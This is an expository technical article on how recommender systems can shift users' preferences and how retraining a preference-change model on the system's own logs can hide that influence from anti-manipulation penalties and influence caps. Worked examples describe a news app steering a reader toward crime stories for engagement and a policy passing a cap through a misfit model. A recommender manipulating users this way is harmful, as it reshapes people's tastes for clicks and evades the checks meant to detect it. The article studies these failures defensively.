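# Feedback loops when an AI policy generates the data used to retrain its model of human preference change

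## What is the loop, and how does it arise?

A recommender system chooses which items, such as news stories, videos or songs, to show a person. It learns to choose from records of how people responded to its earlier choices. What it shows can also change what people like, so its training data come partly from people whose tastes it has helped to form. Researchers call this a feedback loop. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes how users' choices supply the data that train a recommender, which influences what users choose next, and how those new choices are used to retrain it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyzes a similar loop, in which a platform retrains a generative model on the outputs its users picked while the users' preferences drift toward whatever the model produces.

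Some researchers try to guard against harmful influence by training a second model to predict how a system's actions change people's preferences, then using the predictions to steer the system away from manipulation. This safeguard can be no better than the predictions. Once the system is running, the data for retraining the second model come from people the system has already influenced. In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue that designers rarely account for this two-way influence, and they call for mathematical models of it. A model of preference change is one such model, but retraining it on data from people the system has influenced makes it part of the loop it describes.

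### A news recommender and its parts

Suppose a news app shows each reader one lead story a day. One reader opens 40% of the lead stories on most topics but only 30% of those about crime. Each crime lead raises this reader's interest in crime by one percentage point, up to a ceiling of 60%. An app built to maximize today's clicks would not lead with crime. An app built to maximize clicks over a year would lead with crime every day. It would lose about half a click in total over the first ten days, but once the reader's interest in crime passed 40%, it would get more clicks per day than it would from other topics. This could happen without anyone at the company wanting the reader to care more about crime. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trace the incentive to the fact that some preferences are easier to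 satisfy than others, so any system trained for long-term engagement can increase engagement by moving people toward them.

The app's policy is the rule it uses to pick the lead story. In Carroll and colleagues' setup, a policy takes everything the system has shown a user and everything the user has chosen, and returns the next list of items.

The interaction log records what the app showed and how readers responded. Real logs can be sparse. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) describes a log from Yahoo's front page that recorded, for each visit, some information about the user, the article displayed, and whether the user clicked. The log held no responses to articles the page had not displayed.

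A preference-dynamics model learns to predict how a person's preferences change in response to what the system does. For the news app, it forecasts a reader's interest in crime next week, given the leads the reader sees this week. The log doesn't record interest, so the model has to infer it from clicks. Carroll and colleagues do this by assuming they know how preferences turn into choices. Their network outputs a range of possible next preferences with a probability for each, and training adjusts the network until the choices those preferences imply match the choices in the log. The news app uses the simplest link between preferences and choices, where interest in crime is the chance that the reader opens a crime lead.

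The last part is the anti-manipulation objective, a training objective that penalizes or removes the incentive to gain reward by changing people's preferences. The news app's objective is expected clicks minus a penalty that grows with the gap between the reader's predicted interest under the policy and the baseline trajectory. The baseline trajectory is how the reader's interest would have developed without the policy or under some reference policy. Carroll and colleagues use a penalized objective of this general kind, with random recommendations as one of their references. The preference-dynamics model produces both sides of the gap, and nobody measures either directly.

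### One turn of the loop

*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes an ordinary recommender as a loop with three stages: collecting data from users, learning a model from the data, and serving the model's recommendations back to users. Adding a model of how users' preferences change makes the loop longer.

1. The company fits the preference-dynamics model to logs that earlier policies produced.
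2. It trains a new policy against the model. The model stands in for the readers: the policy proposes a lead, the model returns a simulated click and an updated interest, and the anti-manipulation objective scores the result. The new policy may try sequences of stories that no earlier policy ever produced, and there the model has to extrapolate. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and put their hope in logs from many different policies.
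3. The company deploys the new policy to real readers.
4. The app logs what the new policy showed and what the readers opened.
5. The company refits the preference-dynamics model, with the new logs added to the old or put in their place, and trains the next policy against the refitted model.

Carroll and colleagues propose a way to judge a policy before deployment, but they do not follow the model through later refits. Much of what we can say about those later rounds is therefore inferred from neighbouring fields, such as performative prediction, which studies predictive models whose deployment changes the data they predict.

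In the first round, the logs come from policies developed independently of the preference-dynamics model, whereas in the second they come from a policy that the company trained against it. Any error in the model has therefore affected the policy, which in turn has affected the data available to correct that error. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google gave an early warning about the general problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, which notes that a model may influence the selection of its own future training data. Such loops are harder to detect when they work slowly, the paper adds, as they may when the operator seldom updates the model.

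### Why operators retrain

Operators could avoid the loop by fitting the model once and never retraining it, but the conditions it was fitted to would change. Yoo, Kang and Tong (2025), in *Continual Recommender Systems*, describe a setting in which users' interests, the available items and their popularity all shift continuously. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026), a study of music and podcast listening, attributes the drift to seasons, new releases, whether people are commuting or at home, and changes in their lives. A recommender that nobody updates predicts listeners' choices less and less well, and the same is presumably true of a model of preference change.

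That list of causes omits the recommender's influence. A log entry looks the same whether a listener's taste changed after a new job or after a year of recommendations. The study's methods for choosing training data score each listening history by how closely it resembles histories from the most recent month. This is a reasonable way to keep up with drift, but it favours the data that the current policy has had the most time to shape.

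Retraining costs money and effort, so operators do not respond to every discrepancy. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) puts this into a small formal model. A platform runs a policy suited to an old estimate of a user's taste, *m*₀, and new data suggest a different estimate, *m*. Write *G*(*a*; *m*) for the payoff from a policy suited to *a* when the user's taste is really *m*. The platform updates only if

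*G*(*m*; *m*) − *G*(*m*₀; *m*) > *K*,

where *K* covers retraining, engineering and internal approval. Estimates close to *m*₀ fall into an "inaction zone" and change nothing. A platform that underestimates a user's taste for some category may therefore get routine feedback too weak to move it, even where feedback from a period of deliberately showing more of that category would have done so. An error can outlast the evidence against it simply because fixing it does not look worth the cost.

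There is no public information on how often real platforms repeat the loop. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that outside researchers have no information on retraining schedules, and typically have data on what users chose but not on the recommendations that came before.

### What deployment changes

Deploying a policy changes two things at once, and it is easy to run them together.

One thing the policy changes is the content of the logs. If the news app stops leading with crime for new readers, its logs will contain nothing about how new readers respond to crime leads, even if the readers themselves don't change. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, call this an "ML model feedback loop" and give examples from outside recommendation. A lender learns about repayment only from people who received loans, and an employer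 learns about the skills only of candidates it hired. The policy affects which situations the logs record, as well as which actions. For example, an app that has pushed most of its readers' interest in crime above 50% will log few encounters with readers at 30%.

The policy can also change the people. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. If a crash predictor is trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads, the distribution has shifted, but the shift is not auto-induced because the predictor did not cause the snow. They distinguish two forms in recommendation. The user base can change, as when an outlet that publishes inflammatory stories attracts readers with extreme views and drives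 moderate ones away. A given user's interests can also change, as with the news reader who goes from opening 30% of crime leads to opening 60%.

When users leave, it can be hard to tell from the data the system collects. Pagan and colleagues give the example of speech recognition products that work poorly for non-native speakers. Those speakers stop using the product, so later training data come from native speakers, and the model gets even worse for the people who left.

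A user's recorded behavior can change even when the user's preferences have not. Pagan and colleagues separate loops that affect a person's actual characteristics from loops that affect only the features a system observes. For example, the time a user spends on a kind of content depends on how much of it the system has suggested, whether or not their interests have changed. A preference-dynamics model has to distinguish real changes in preference from changes in recorded behavior, using the log alone.

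The distinction also affects whether more data can fix the problem. If the logs lack crime leads for new readers, the app can show some to new readers and see how they respond. But if a year of crime leads has changed a reader, more logging will describe the reader as they are now, and the app can no longer observe how they would have responded before the change.

Auto-induced shift is not bad in itself. In an example from Krueger and colleagues, a system warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, the data change because drivers avoid the crashes it predicted. A reader may likewise come to care about local politics because the app led with good reporting on it. Krueger and colleagues do not want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. A designer who wants to penalize manipulation therefore needs some way to tell which changes are manipulative, and the baseline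 trajectory is one attempt to provide it.

### Errors that new data expose, and errors they do not

Suppose the preference-dynamics model wrongly predicts that crime leads have no effect on anybody's interest. For a reader who already opens 45% of crime leads, the penalty is then zero and crime scores higher than every other topic, so the policy leads with crime every day. Fifteen days later the reader is opening 60% of crime leads, although the model had predicted 45%. The new logs include this increase, so the next refit will change the prediction.

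Now suppose the model errs the other way. From a few unrepresentative entries in the old logs, it estimates that each crime lead raises interest by five points, when the true increase is one. The penalty then outweighs the clicks, so the policy never leads with crime for readers like this one. The logs therefore gain no new evidence about the effect, and refitting the model gives five points again. This is a blind spot, meaning an effect or situation that the model gets wrong without the logged data revealing the error. It can persist through any number of refits, however many readers the app has.

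The same asymmetry appears in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a draft chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, explains that a system planning with an overly optimistic model tends to find the error quickly, because it tries to get the predicted reward and fails. For example, a program that plans to use a blocked path through a maze will run into the barrier, but if a shortcut opens somewhere the program has no reason to go, it may not detect the error in its model "for a long time, if ever."

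The textbook's account doesn't carry over to the news app, where the dangerous mistake is to treat crime leads as harmless. On that account, the policy should act on the mistake and so expose it. A maze program can do this because it observes when it fails to get a reward. The app observes only clicks, never the penalty, which depends on a baseline trajectory that no reader experienced.

The crime leads may have raised the interest of the reader who went from 45% to 60%, or that interest may have been rising anyway, perhaps because of a much-discussed trial. If every similar reader saw a crime lead every day, the logs contain no comparison group, and both explanations fit the clicks equally well. If the refitted model attributes the rise to the trial, it will predict clicks accurately even if the crime leads were the real cause. But it will also predict that interest would have risen just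 as much on the baseline trajectory, so the gap and the penalty will be zero and the policy will keep leading with crime.

Better click predictions after a refit are therefore weak evidence that the safeguard works. The existence of a loop does not show that it fails, either, since Pagan and colleagues find that feedback loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce a bias. The question is when retraining improves the model's account of the policy's influence on people, and when it preserves the model's errors.

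## How do anti-manipulation objectives use a model of preference change?

An error in a preference-dynamics model matters only if the anti-manipulation objective relies on the quantity the model gets wrong. Proposed objectives rely on the model in different ways. One penalizes predicted changes in preference, another scores each action as if the system could not affect preferences, and a third limits how much a policy may change preferences. Only Carroll and colleagues, who proposed the penalty in 2022, tested their objective with a preference-dynamics model learned from logs.

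### Inferring preferences from choices

In Carroll and colleagues' setup, the user picks one item from each list. The choice depends on an unobserved internal state, which contains the user's preferences and anything else that shapes later behavior, such as what the user expects the recommender to show next. The next internal state depends on the current one and on the list.

Carroll and colleagues take the link from preferences to choices as known, because they thought that learning it together with the dynamics would be too difficult. They represent the user's preferences as a vector *u* and an item as a vector *x*. The product *x*·*u* measures how much the user values the item, and it grows as the two match better. The probability that the user picks *x* from the list *s* is then proportional to

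(share of *s* that consists of items like *x*) × exp(*β* *x*·*u*).

The number *β* sets how consistent the user's choices are. The user picks at random from the list when *β* is zero and nearly always picks the best match when *β* is high.

The network that predicts the next preferences from the user's history is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The assumed choice model converts its predictions into a probability for each item:

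*P*(*x* | history, *s*) = Σ*ᵤ* *P*(*x* | *u*, *s*) · *P*(*u* | history).

Training raises this probability for the items that users really picked.

Different beliefs about a user's preferences can imply exactly the same choices, in which case no amount of logged choice data can distinguish them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this but report that it caused no trouble in their experiments, where they restricted the network's output to a mix of four bell-shaped curves. They also found that predictions stayed close to the best achievable when the assumed choice model was moderately wrong, and got worse with larger errors. A wrong choice model also predicted choices less well, so designers can compare candidate models using real data.

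### Simulated futures and simulated pasts

To forecast how a new policy would change a user's preferences, Carroll and colleagues give the network the user's real history and let the new policy pick the next list. They sample the user's choice from the network's predictions, add the list and the choice to the history, and repeat until the end of the forecast. Averaging over many runs gives the expected path of the user's preferences.

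A forecast of this kind starts from users' current preferences. Earlier policies may already have pushed some users to extremes, and Carroll and colleagues warn that a forecast starting there will miss the harm. They therefore also estimate what a user's preferences would have been if another policy had served that user from the beginning. Since no log contains these alternative histories, they use one network to infer the user's initial preferences from later choices and another to predict how those preferences would have developed under the alternative policy.

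The networks recover the initial preferences but not the rest of the initial internal state. In tests, the alternative histories were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary forecasts. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because the starting point is only approximate and because the network has to predict behavior under a policy unlike the ones in its training data. The penalty relies on these alternative histories because each simulated user needs a baseline trajectory as well as a predicted one during training.

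### The two baselines and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues name some preference changes that they are willing to call safe and penalize departures from them, without trying to define harmful change. The simplest safe baseline is that the user's initial preferences stay the same. They call this "very crude" because people's preferences change anyway.

The other baseline is meant to capture natural change. Ideally, it would describe how the user's preferences would develop if the user could see and weigh all the available content. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so the baseline instead uses one whose recommender picks content at random.

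They measure the gap between the two courses by how much the user values the items picked under the policy. Write *uₜ* for the user's preferences under the policy at step *t*, *bₜ* for the baseline preferences at the same step, and *xₜ* for the item the user picks under the policy. The gap is

*D*(*u*, *b*) = Σ*ₜ* E[*xₜ*·*uₜ* − *xₜ*·*bₜ*].

This measure counts a preference change only if the change affects how much the user likes the items picked. It is negative if the user ends up liking them less than the baseline user would, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

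The full objective is engagement minus a weighted gap for each baseline, where *u*₀ stands for the initial preferences and *rₜ* for the preferences under a random recommender:

Σ*ₜ* E[*xₜ*·*uₜ*] − *ν*₁ *D*(*u*, *u*₀) − *ν*₂ *D*(*u*, *r*).

Substituting the definition of *D* and rescaling gives a simpler form:

Σ*ₜ* E[*xₜ*·*uₜ* + *ν*₁′ *xₜ*·*u*₀ + *ν*₂′ *xₜ*·*rₜ*].

Here *ν*₁′ = *ν*₁ / (1 − *ν*₁ − *ν*₂), and likewise for *ν*₂′, provided *ν*₁ + *ν*₂ < 1. The policy is now rewarded for items that would please three versions of the user: the actual one, the original one, and the one a random recommender would have produced. The experiments weight the three equally, with *ν*₁ = *ν*₂ = 1/3.

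In the news app example, the outcome depends heavily on the weights and the baseline. Once daily crime leads have raised the reader's interest from 30% to 60%, a crime lead brings 0.6 expected clicks, compared with 0.3 at the baseline. With a single penalty of weight *ν* on this 0.3 gap, the crime lead scores 0.6 − 0.3*ν*, while a lead on another topic scores 0.4. Over a long enough period, the policy will therefore still push the reader toward crime unless *ν* is at least two-thirds. If the model wrongly puts the baseline at 50%, because it attributes most of the rise to a much-discussed trial, the estimated gap shrinks to 0.1. Even with a weight of one, the crime lead then scores 0.5, which is still higher than the other lead's 0.4.

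### How the penalty performed

Testing the method requires knowing users' true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues simulated users. Preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the two, which ranges from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the opposite. Users start with preferences around 130°. They choose more consistently when their preferences are near 80°, and much more consistently near 270°, which makes them easier to please there. They also tend to adopt preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy. A recommender that plans ahead can therefore gain by moving users toward 270°, whereas under random recommendations they tend to drift toward 80°. Carroll and colleagues chose this setup to make the incentive to manipulate appear, and they caution that some real settings may not have it.

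The logs contained 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, with 7,500 for training and 2,500 for validation. In half of them, the recommender showed lists that each concentrated on one type of content, picked at random. In the other half, it showed an even spread of all content 80% of the time and a random concentrated list otherwise. The random-recommender baseline shows that same even spread, so the network had plenty of data close to the baseline. The recommender picked lists at random in both halves, regardless of the user's earlier choices, an advantage that a trained recommender's logs would lack.

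Carroll and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train some policies on the true simulated users ("oracle" training) and others on the learned model. They also scored the policies on both. The scores below are totals per trajectory.

| Policy | Scored by | Value to actual user | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-recommender preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized, oracle training | True users | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
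| Penalized, oracle training | True users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Unpenalized, trained on the model | True users | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Unpenalized, trained on the model | Learned model | 6.49 | −0.80 | 1.48 | 7.17 |
| Penalized, trained on the model | True users | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |
| Penalized, trained on the model | Learned model | 5.78 | 4.94 | 4.41 | 15.15 |

With oracle training, the penalty raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05. The penalized policy was trained to maximize this sum, so the increase mainly shows that the training worked. Plots of the users' preferences are better evidence of the penalty's effect. The unpenalized policy gathered users into one small region, while the penalized one kept them closer to both baselines. The penalty also reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that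 depends on engagement might disagree.

Planning only one step ahead did not have the same effect as the penalty. An unpenalized policy that maximized immediate engagement also moved users toward 270°, though less strongly, and reached a sum of 9.69.

The learned model worked well for training. A penalized policy trained entirely on it scored 15.52 with the true users, close to the 16.05 from oracle training. The model was much less reliable for evaluating the unpenalized policy, estimating a sum of 7.17 when the true sum was 3.36.

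Nearly all of that error is in the baseline. The model predicted how much users would value the items almost exactly, with 6.49 against a true 6.40. But it estimated that users would have liked the items moderately well (1.48) if a random recommender had served them, when in truth they would have disliked them (−1.83). The shift that the penalty should measure was therefore 8.23, but the model estimated it at 5.01, missing about two-fifths of it. A company could check the engagement prediction against its logs without detecting this error.

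The model overrated both unpenalized policies and slightly underrated both penalized ones. A likely reason is that the unpenalized policies shifted users toward preferences that few logged users had reached, while the penalized ones kept them near preferences that were common in the logs. Carroll and colleagues stress that the model still ranked the penalized policies above the unpenalized ones, but the gap between the two groups was about ten points or more. The two penalized policies differed by only half a point, and the model ranked them in the wrong order.

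Errors of this size also occur with real users. *UserArena* (2026) compares simulators of online shoppers with a live experiment in which a company ran two ranking policies side by side. The best simulator reproduced 71% of the true difference in click-through rate, and the others reproduced between 0.4% and 215% of it. A company can't check a model's estimates of preferences this way, because it can't measure preferences directly as it can clicks.

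Carroll and colleagues fitted their model once and did not refit it on data from the new policy. Their experiment therefore shows that a penalty can work with a model trained on varied, largely random data, but it doesn't show how a round of retraining would change the model's errors.

### Removing the incentive

A penalty is meant to outweigh what the policy gains by changing preferences. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) instead try to remove that gain. They start from the problem that it is hard to say which preferences a system should encourage. They call part of a situation "delicate state" if it is hard to write a reward for and if deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, because a designer may have no defensible way to rank them in a reward. The system is free to optimize the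 rest of the situation, such as whether readers come back to the app.

One method uses a causal influence diagram, a graph whose variables include the system's action and its reward, with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. *Agent Incentives* (2021) shows that a system can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that variable, to its reward. In a news app rewarded for clicks, today's lead story affects the reader's interest in crime, which affects later clicks, so there is such a path through the reader's interest.

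A path-specific objective gives an action credit only for effects that reach the reward without passing through the delicate state, *Z*. The designer chooses a default action, *ā*, and predicts how *Z* would develop after it. The score for another action, *a*, is the expected return from taking *a* when *Z* takes the values it would have had after *ā* and everything else responds to *a*.

In the news app, suppose the reader's interest in crime stays at 30% by default. Every crime lead then scores 0.3, however many came before it, and other topics score 0.4. The policy never gains by leading with crime, and the designer doesn't have to set a penalty weight. The score doesn't depend on how far the policy would actually shift the reader's interest, so errors in predicting that shift don't affect it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes the general approach as hiding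 an incentive by optimizing with a deliberately inaccurate causal model, in which the system's outputs have no effect on certain parts of the user's state.

A policy with no incentive to change preferences may still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require stability, meaning that such side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but not under random fumbling. They tested the objective in a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. The objective slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even a random recommender caused some drift.

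The designer can set the default course by predicting how preferences would develop under a trusted policy, assuming a rule for how they normally develop, or holding them where they are. *Agent Incentives* describes a version of the last option, in which the designer learns a model of the user's preferences, freezes it, and rewards the system for the clicks the frozen model predicts.

When a recommender's objective holds preferences where they are, any influence the policy has already had, even by accident, becomes part of the next baseline. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the effect with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, while a person blocks the short path. Pushing the person into the river and taking the short path earns a reward of 10, and going the long way round earns 1. An agent with a path-specific objective goes the long way. But if a random error makes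 it push the person in, it then takes the short path, because the person's position in the river is now the starting point. Farquhar and colleagues often want this flexibility. In a recommender, though, if the news reader has somehow reached 60%, a crime lead now scores 0.6 and the app has an incentive to keep leading with crime.

The method also requires a good deal of causal knowledge. The designer must draw the graph, decide which variables are delicate, and observe those variables at least in part. Estimating the effect along the permitted paths is harder still. Suppose a crime lead makes the reader stay longer in the app. The longer visit produces more clicks, which the objective should count. It also exposes the reader to more crime stories, which raises the reader's interest in crime and so produces clicks that the objective should ignore. To separate the two effects, the designer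 must estimate how much a reader would click if the visit were long but the reader's interest changed only as much as it would in a visit of normal length. No real reader can be observed under both conditions at once.

This is a problem of identification, which concerns whether even unlimited data of a given kind could determine a quantity. Farquhar and colleagues note that beyond a single step, even experiments cannot identify these effects without further assumptions. A simulator can compute them because a programmer can fix the reader's interest at 30% while the rest of the simulation runs. But a simulator for a recommender would itself have to contain a model of how readers respond.

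### Limiting total influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat influence on preferences as unavoidable and often desirable, so they set a limit on it. Their "bounded influence" criterion compares a policy *π* with a reference policy *π*₀. If *θₜ* is a person's preferences at time *t*, and *d* is some measure of distance, the gap at that time is

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E*π*[*θₜ*], E*π*₀[*θₜ*]).

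A policy is acceptable only if the gaps add up to no more than a budget *B* and no single gap exceeds a cap *δ*. The system may maximize its estimate of the person's well-being only among acceptable policies.

The budget limits the total shift added up over the year, so it can allow a large shift that the cap would prevent. Suppose the news reader's interest would stay at 30% under the reference policy, and the company sets a budget of 1,000 percentage-point days for the year. The app could lead with crime every day for the last 47 days of the year and raise the reader's interest to 60% without exceeding the budget. A cap of ten points would stop it after ten crime leads.

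Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits the size of the gap at each moment, so a sudden ten-point jump and a slow ten-point drift both pass. The formula also compares averages, so if a policy is equally likely to raise a person's interest by 20 points or lower it by 20, the two changes can cancel and leave a gap of zero. A company that adopted the criterion would probably want to compare whole distributions.

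Kanwal and Tran propose a framework but report no experiment. They say that designers would have to learn how preferences change, so the limit is only as reliable as the learned model. Carroll and colleagues' model underestimated the gap by two-fifths for the unpenalized policy. With the same error, a policy could exceed its budget by two-thirds and still pass.

### Disagreement over the baseline

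All these objectives compare people with some version of themselves that the system did not influence, and researchers disagree about which version should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this disagreement in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process models step-by-step planning using states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a fixed reward for each step. The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state, which determines how they would judge each step, and lets the system's actions change that state. A policy influences someone if it makes those judgments develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing.

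In one example, a system can show a user conspiracy theories. He rates seeing them at −100 at first, but at +100 once he believes them. A system that maximizes the ratings he gives at each step will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans more than two steps ahead.

Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this, but only if he starts out a sceptic. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learn his preferences, the system will work to keep him one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues add that periodically retraining the model of his preferences may not help, because he may tell the designers again that he wants to stay as he is.

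They place the 2022 penalty and path-specific objectives in one family, which judges each step by the preferences the person would have had without the system. This avoids holding people to their initial preferences, but it excludes the goal of helping them do better than they would have alone, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. It can also allow unwanted influence. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves the ambition he would have had anyway encourages him to become one, and he then finds that he hates it.

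The random recommender has its own problem because random recommendations also change people. If the news app picks at random among ten topics, the reader gets a crime lead about once every ten days and reaches 60% after about 300 days. A policy that leads with crime every day brings the reader to 60% in 30 days. By the end of the year, the reader is at the same level under both policies, so a penalty on the difference between them has fallen to zero.

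Kanwal and Tran would let the baseline depend on the setting. For some systems it might be minimal intervention, and for an educational system it might be the influence of a human tutor. They also doubt that doing nothing is the right baseline when addiction or discrimination is already shaping a person's preferences.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that inaction is often the only acceptable policy. They find this even though they assume the designer knows exactly how preferences change, so better data would not settle which baseline to use. It could still correct a model's estimate of the baseline a designer has chosen.

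### What each objective needs from the model

Deployment produces only one of the quantities in the table below, the trajectory under the policy, and the logs record it only as choices. The model has to estimate the other quantities, and how well it can do so depends on what the logs contain.

| Objective | Trajectory under the policy | Baseline trajectory | Causal effect of an action |
|---|---|---|---|
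| Penalty relative to initial preferences (Carroll and colleagues) | Needed | The person's preferences at the start, inferred from later choices | Effect on the next choice and next preferences, to simulate users during training |
| Penalty relative to a random recommender (Carroll and colleagues) | Needed | The same person's preferences under random recommendations | Effect on the next choice and next preferences, to simulate users during training |
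| Path-specific objective, preferences held fixed (Farquhar and colleagues) | Not needed, apart from current preferences | Current preferences, held constant | Effect on reward by paths that avoid preferences |
| Path-specific objective, default policy (Farquhar and colleagues) | Not needed, apart from current preferences | Preferences under the default policy | Effect on reward by paths that avoid preferences |
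| Bounded influence (Kanwal and Tran) | Average preferences at each time | Average preferences under the reference policy at each time | Not needed to check a given policy, but needed to search for one in simulation |

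## Why can the logs hide the policy's own influence?

When a reader's interest in crime rises, a company may be unable to tell from a single policy's logs how much of the rise the policy caused. A model with only two unknown numbers shows how this can happen, even if the company measures preferences exactly and has unlimited data.

### Persistence and influence

Let *u*(*t*) be a reader's interest in crime in week *t*, relative to an ordinary level of zero. Let *x*(*t*) be the extra crime news the app recommends to this reader that week, on top of what every reader gets. Interest then develops as

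*u*(*t*+1) = *a*·*u*(*t*) + *b*·*x*(*t*) + noise.

Persistence, *a*, is the share of this week's interest that would last until next week without extra recommendations. Influence, *b*, is how much one unit of extra crime news raises next week's interest. Suppose the true values are *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.2.

The app's policy matches its recommendations to the reader's interest, so *x*(*t*) = *u*(*t*). Substituting this into the equation gives

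*u*(*t*+1) = (*a* + *b*)·*u*(*t*) + noise = 0.9·*u*(*t*) + noise.

If the company plots next week's interest against this week's, it will find a line with a slope of 0.9. The slope is the sum of persistence and influence, but the company can't tell from the logs how much each contributes. With estimates *â* and *b̂*, the prediction error is (0.9 − *â* − *b̂*)·*u*(*t*) plus the noise, so every pair that adds up to 0.9 predicts equally well. Data from more readers and more weeks makes the estimate of the slope more precise but doesn't rule out any of these pairs. The noise doesn't help separate persistence from influence either, because a chance rise in interest brings an equal rise in recommendations.

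*Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard least-squares formula for estimating *a* and *b*, which requires inverting a matrix built from the logged values of *u* and *x*. When *u* and *x* are always equal, that matrix has no inverse.

### Three fits, three penalties

Ignoring noise, a reader who starts at *u* = 1 has an interest of 0.9⁵ = 0.59 after five weeks under the policy. On a baseline trajectory without extra recommendations, it would be *a*⁵. The estimated influence is the difference between the two.

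| Fit (*a*, *b*) | Interest after five weeks under the policy | Interest after five weeks without extra recommendations | Estimated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0) | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0 |
| (0.45, 0.45) | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| (0.7, 0.2), the true values | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

All three fits are equally good, but if the company's anti-manipulation objective capped influence at 0.3, the policy would pass under the first fit and fail under the other two.

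The fitting method determines which of these numbers the company gets. An analyst who explains as much as possible by persistence, and looks for influence only in what is left over, gets (0.9, 0). When several pairs fit equally well, many other methods choose the one with the lowest *a*² + *b*². Gradient descent does this in a linear model if both coefficients start at zero, and ridge regression comes close if its penalty on large coefficients is weak. Both give roughly (0.45, 0.45).

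The estimates also depend on the units. If the app logs recommendations as percentages instead of fractions, every value of *x* becomes 100 times larger. The same methods then assign almost all of the 0.9 to influence, and the estimate after five weeks rises to 0.59. Ridge regression would recover the true values if it penalized *b*² 3.5 times as heavily as *a*², but an analyst would have no reason to choose 3.5 without already knowing those values.

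Refitting can also preserve an old error. With *x* = *u*, each step of gradient descent changes *a* and *b* by the same amount, so their difference stays the same. A company that starts from last round's estimates of (0.8, 0) will end at (0.85, 0.05), however much new data it has.

The problem affects some baselines more than others. If the baseline is the reader's initial interest, the company can measure the change under the deployed policy, from 1 to 0.59, without knowing *b*, because the change follows from the slope alone. But to train a new policy, the company has to predict interest under recommendations that no longer equal *u*, which requires *b*.

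Carroll and colleagues' experiment avoided this problem because its logs came from random recommendations.

### What a second policy reveals

Suppose the company now tries a weaker policy, *x*(*t*) = 0.5·*u*(*t*). The slope in the new logs is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8, so the company has two equations:

*a* + *b* = 0.9

*a* + 0.5*b* = 0.8

Subtracting one from the other gives 0.5*b* = 0.1, so *b* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.7. Neither log would have been enough alone.

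More generally, if the policies *x* = *k*₁*u* and *x* = *k*₂*u* produce slopes *s*₁ and *s*₂, then

*b* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / (*k*₁ − *k*₂).

The division magnifies any errors in the slopes, and more so when the policies are more alike. Suppose the company estimates each slope with a standard error of 0.01 and the first policy is *x* = *u*.

| Second policy | Slope in its logs | Standard error of *b* |
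|---|---|---|
| *x* = 0.5*u* | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| *x* = 0.9*u* | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| *x* = 0.98*u* | 0.896 | 0.71 |

With a true value of 0.2, the last estimate is useless. If the two policies are identical, the formula divides by zero.

A wrong model may also predict almost as well as the right one. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, derives the prediction error for data from a mixture of two such policies and shows that the true pair of parameters is the only best fit if and only if the policies differ. By this formula, if half the data come from *x* = *u* and half from *x* = 0.5*u*, the best model that assumes the policy has no influence has a mean squared error only 0.9% above the minimum. If the second policy is *x* = 0.9*u*, the error is only 0.05% above the minimum.

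Retraining produces a series of policies to compare, but they will probably be similar if the company keeps the same objective and trains on similar data. Retraining alone may therefore not reveal the policy's influence, and once it settles on one policy, new logs add no further comparison.

Successive policies also run at different times, so persistence can change between them. Suppose it falls from 0.7 to 0.65, perhaps because a much-discussed trial has ended, just as the app switches from *x* = *u* to *x* = 0.5*u*. The second slope is then 0.75, and the company estimates an influence of 0.3. If the app had switched to *x* = 0.9*u* instead, the estimate would have been 0.7. The company could avoid this error by running both policies in the same weeks on randomly chosen readers.

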